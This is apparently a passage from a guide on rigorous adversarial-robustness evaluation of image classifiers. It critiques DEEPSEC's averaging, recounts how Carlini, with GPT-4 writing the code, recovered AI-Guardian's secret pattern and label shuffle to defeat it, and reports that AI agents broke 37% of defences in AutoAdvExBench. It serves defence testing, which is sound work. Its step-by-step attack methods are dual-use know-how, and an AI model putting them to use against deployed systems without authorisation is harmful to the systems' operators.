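DEEPSEC computed perturbations on undefended models and tested the defended models on them. It therefore measured only how well the perturbations transferred, although the paper described the tests as white-box. It also judged defences by their average result over many attacks, including attacks in different norms. Suppose three attacks leave a model with 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy. The average is 60%, but an attacker would use the third attack.

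Different denominators also distorted the comparison of attacks. Against a PGD-trained defence, a one-step attack towards the least likely class had a success rate of 39%, calculated over only the 134 perturbations that had fooled the undefended model. Its iterative version had a success rate of 16.3%, calculated over all 1,000. The iterative attack therefore fooled the defended model 163 times, about three times as often as the one-step attack, which fooled it about 52 times.

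DEEPSEC gave no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and measured a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run used 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. With this much variation, a five-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

### AI-Guardian

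AI-Guardian is a defence that its developers presented at a leading security conference in 2023. It covers part of each picture with a secret pattern. The network learns to give these pictures shuffled labels, and the defence then reverses the shuffle. An attacker who does not know the pattern or the shuffle should be unable to fool the network. The developers claimed 98% robustness.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, considered AI-Guardian obviously insecure because its reported results failed the checks. The reported attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ distortion of 2.0, twice the pixel range. An attack of that size can turn any picture into any other, so it should always succeed. On MNIST, the success rate of APGD fell from 20% to under 10% as ε rose from 0.75 to 1.0. Replacing the central 90% of a picture reportedly worked less than 15%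 of the time, which would mean that the model had learned to ignore almost all of it.

The developers had not tried to recover the secrets, but Carlini did so in three stages. Carlini first changed one pixel of a black picture at a time to find which pixels the pattern covered, since changing those had no effect on the output. This takes 785 queries for a 28 by 28 MNIST picture. Carlini then worked out the shuffle from the easiest wrong class for each true class, and finally used gradient descent to recover the pattern. With the secrets known, an attack at ε = 0.25 reached its target class 92% of the time and reduced the official model's accuracy to 0%.

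GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a later benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break defences, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences. Asking an agent to attack a new defence can be a useful extra test, but an agent's failure to break it is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

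An attack can have full access to a network and still ignore the defence around it. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, propose a defence that passes each picture through a small, randomly chosen filter before a fixed classifier. An unaware attack computes its gradients on the classifier alone. An aware attack includes the filters and averages the gradient over several random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. For a ViT-B/16 with 80.48% clean accuracy on ImageNet, the paper's own tables give these accuracies under PGD:

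| ε | Unaware | Aware, 5 draws | Aware, 10 draws | Aware, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 8/255, the unaware attack overstates robust accuracy by about 50 points. Guesmi and Shafique themselves caution that unaware results "can overestimate true security".

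Results from an unaware attack may not show whether a defence works. Guesmi and Shafique also trained filters without the part of the method meant to make the filters' gradients differ. On a ResNet, these filters scored 75.66% under the unaware attack, almost the same as the full method's 76.19%. Under the aware attack, they scored 3.70%, while the full method scored 53.78%.

The aware results may still be too high. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so accuracy had not levelled off. The paper's main comparison uses only 5 draws and reports 56.74% at 4/255, about 18 points more than with 20 draws. It also reports 64.17% for an attack that computes gradients as if the filters left the picture unchanged. That shortcut is useful for layers without usable gradients, but these filters are differentiable, so it discards information and weakens the attack.

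For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choice and checking that the attack succeeds, then restoring the randomness gradually. Adding a gradient-free attack may not be enough to establish whether the defence is robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that such attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles whose members mask gradients. Attacks need less adaptation for a model with plain adversarial training, because the finished classifier is an ordinary network.

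### How many pictures to test

If a test uses N randomly chosen pictures and measures an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

| Pictures | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses 1,024 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 50% accuracy. That is precise enough to tell a robust model from a weak one, but not to rank two models whose accuracies differ by one point.

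You can sometimes tell from the reported percentages that a sample was small. Guesmi and Shafique list nine results for their ResNet with JPEG compression at quality 75, and all nine correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 189. For example, 62.96% is 119 pictures and 35.45% is 67. This suggests that at least part of their comparison used only 189 pictures, which would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a result of 50%.

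Testing two models on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, because only the pictures on which they differ affect it. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 60 are still classified correctly after perturbation only by model A, and 30 only by model B. Model A leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √90 / 1,000, or 1.9 points. The lead is probably real, even though each model's own accuracy is uncertain by up to 3.1 points.

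These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of pictures, not errors that the attack missed or differences between training runs. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds to reduce the effect of chance in training.

### What to report

Cinà and colleagues list mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven attack effort as common sources of bias. Readers can detect these only if the report gives the details, and releasing the code and the exact model helps most. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-tested published defences and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

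A result from the CIFAR-10 example could read: "On all 10,000 test pictures, clean accuracy is 82.4%. Under untargeted white-box PGD (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 on the [0, 1] scale, 1,000 steps of 2/255, cross-entropy loss), accuracy is 34.4% ± 0.9 points." The full report should include:

- The question, including what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and the reason for each ε.
- The exact model, how its developers trained it, and any random or non-differentiable parts.
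- The number of pictures, how the tester chose them, and clean accuracy on those same pictures.
- The norm, pixel scale and picture size, with the largest perturbation measured after clipping and any rounding.
- For noise, σ, the number of draws per picture, and whether σ matches the attack's ℓ2 length.
- For FGSM and PGD, the library and version, loss, step size, steps, starting points and restarts.
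- For Carlini-Wagner, κ, the searches over c, the steps and learning rate, how the tester chose the target class, and the number of failures.
- Robust accuracy over all pictures, using the worst result for each, with a margin of error and a curve over several values of ε.
- The distances for the most fragile pictures, such as the lowest 1% and 5%. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out, 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 gives no information about the pictures that are easiest to attack.
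- The result of every check, including failures that the tester could not explain.
- The attack adapted to the defence, or the reason that the model needs none.
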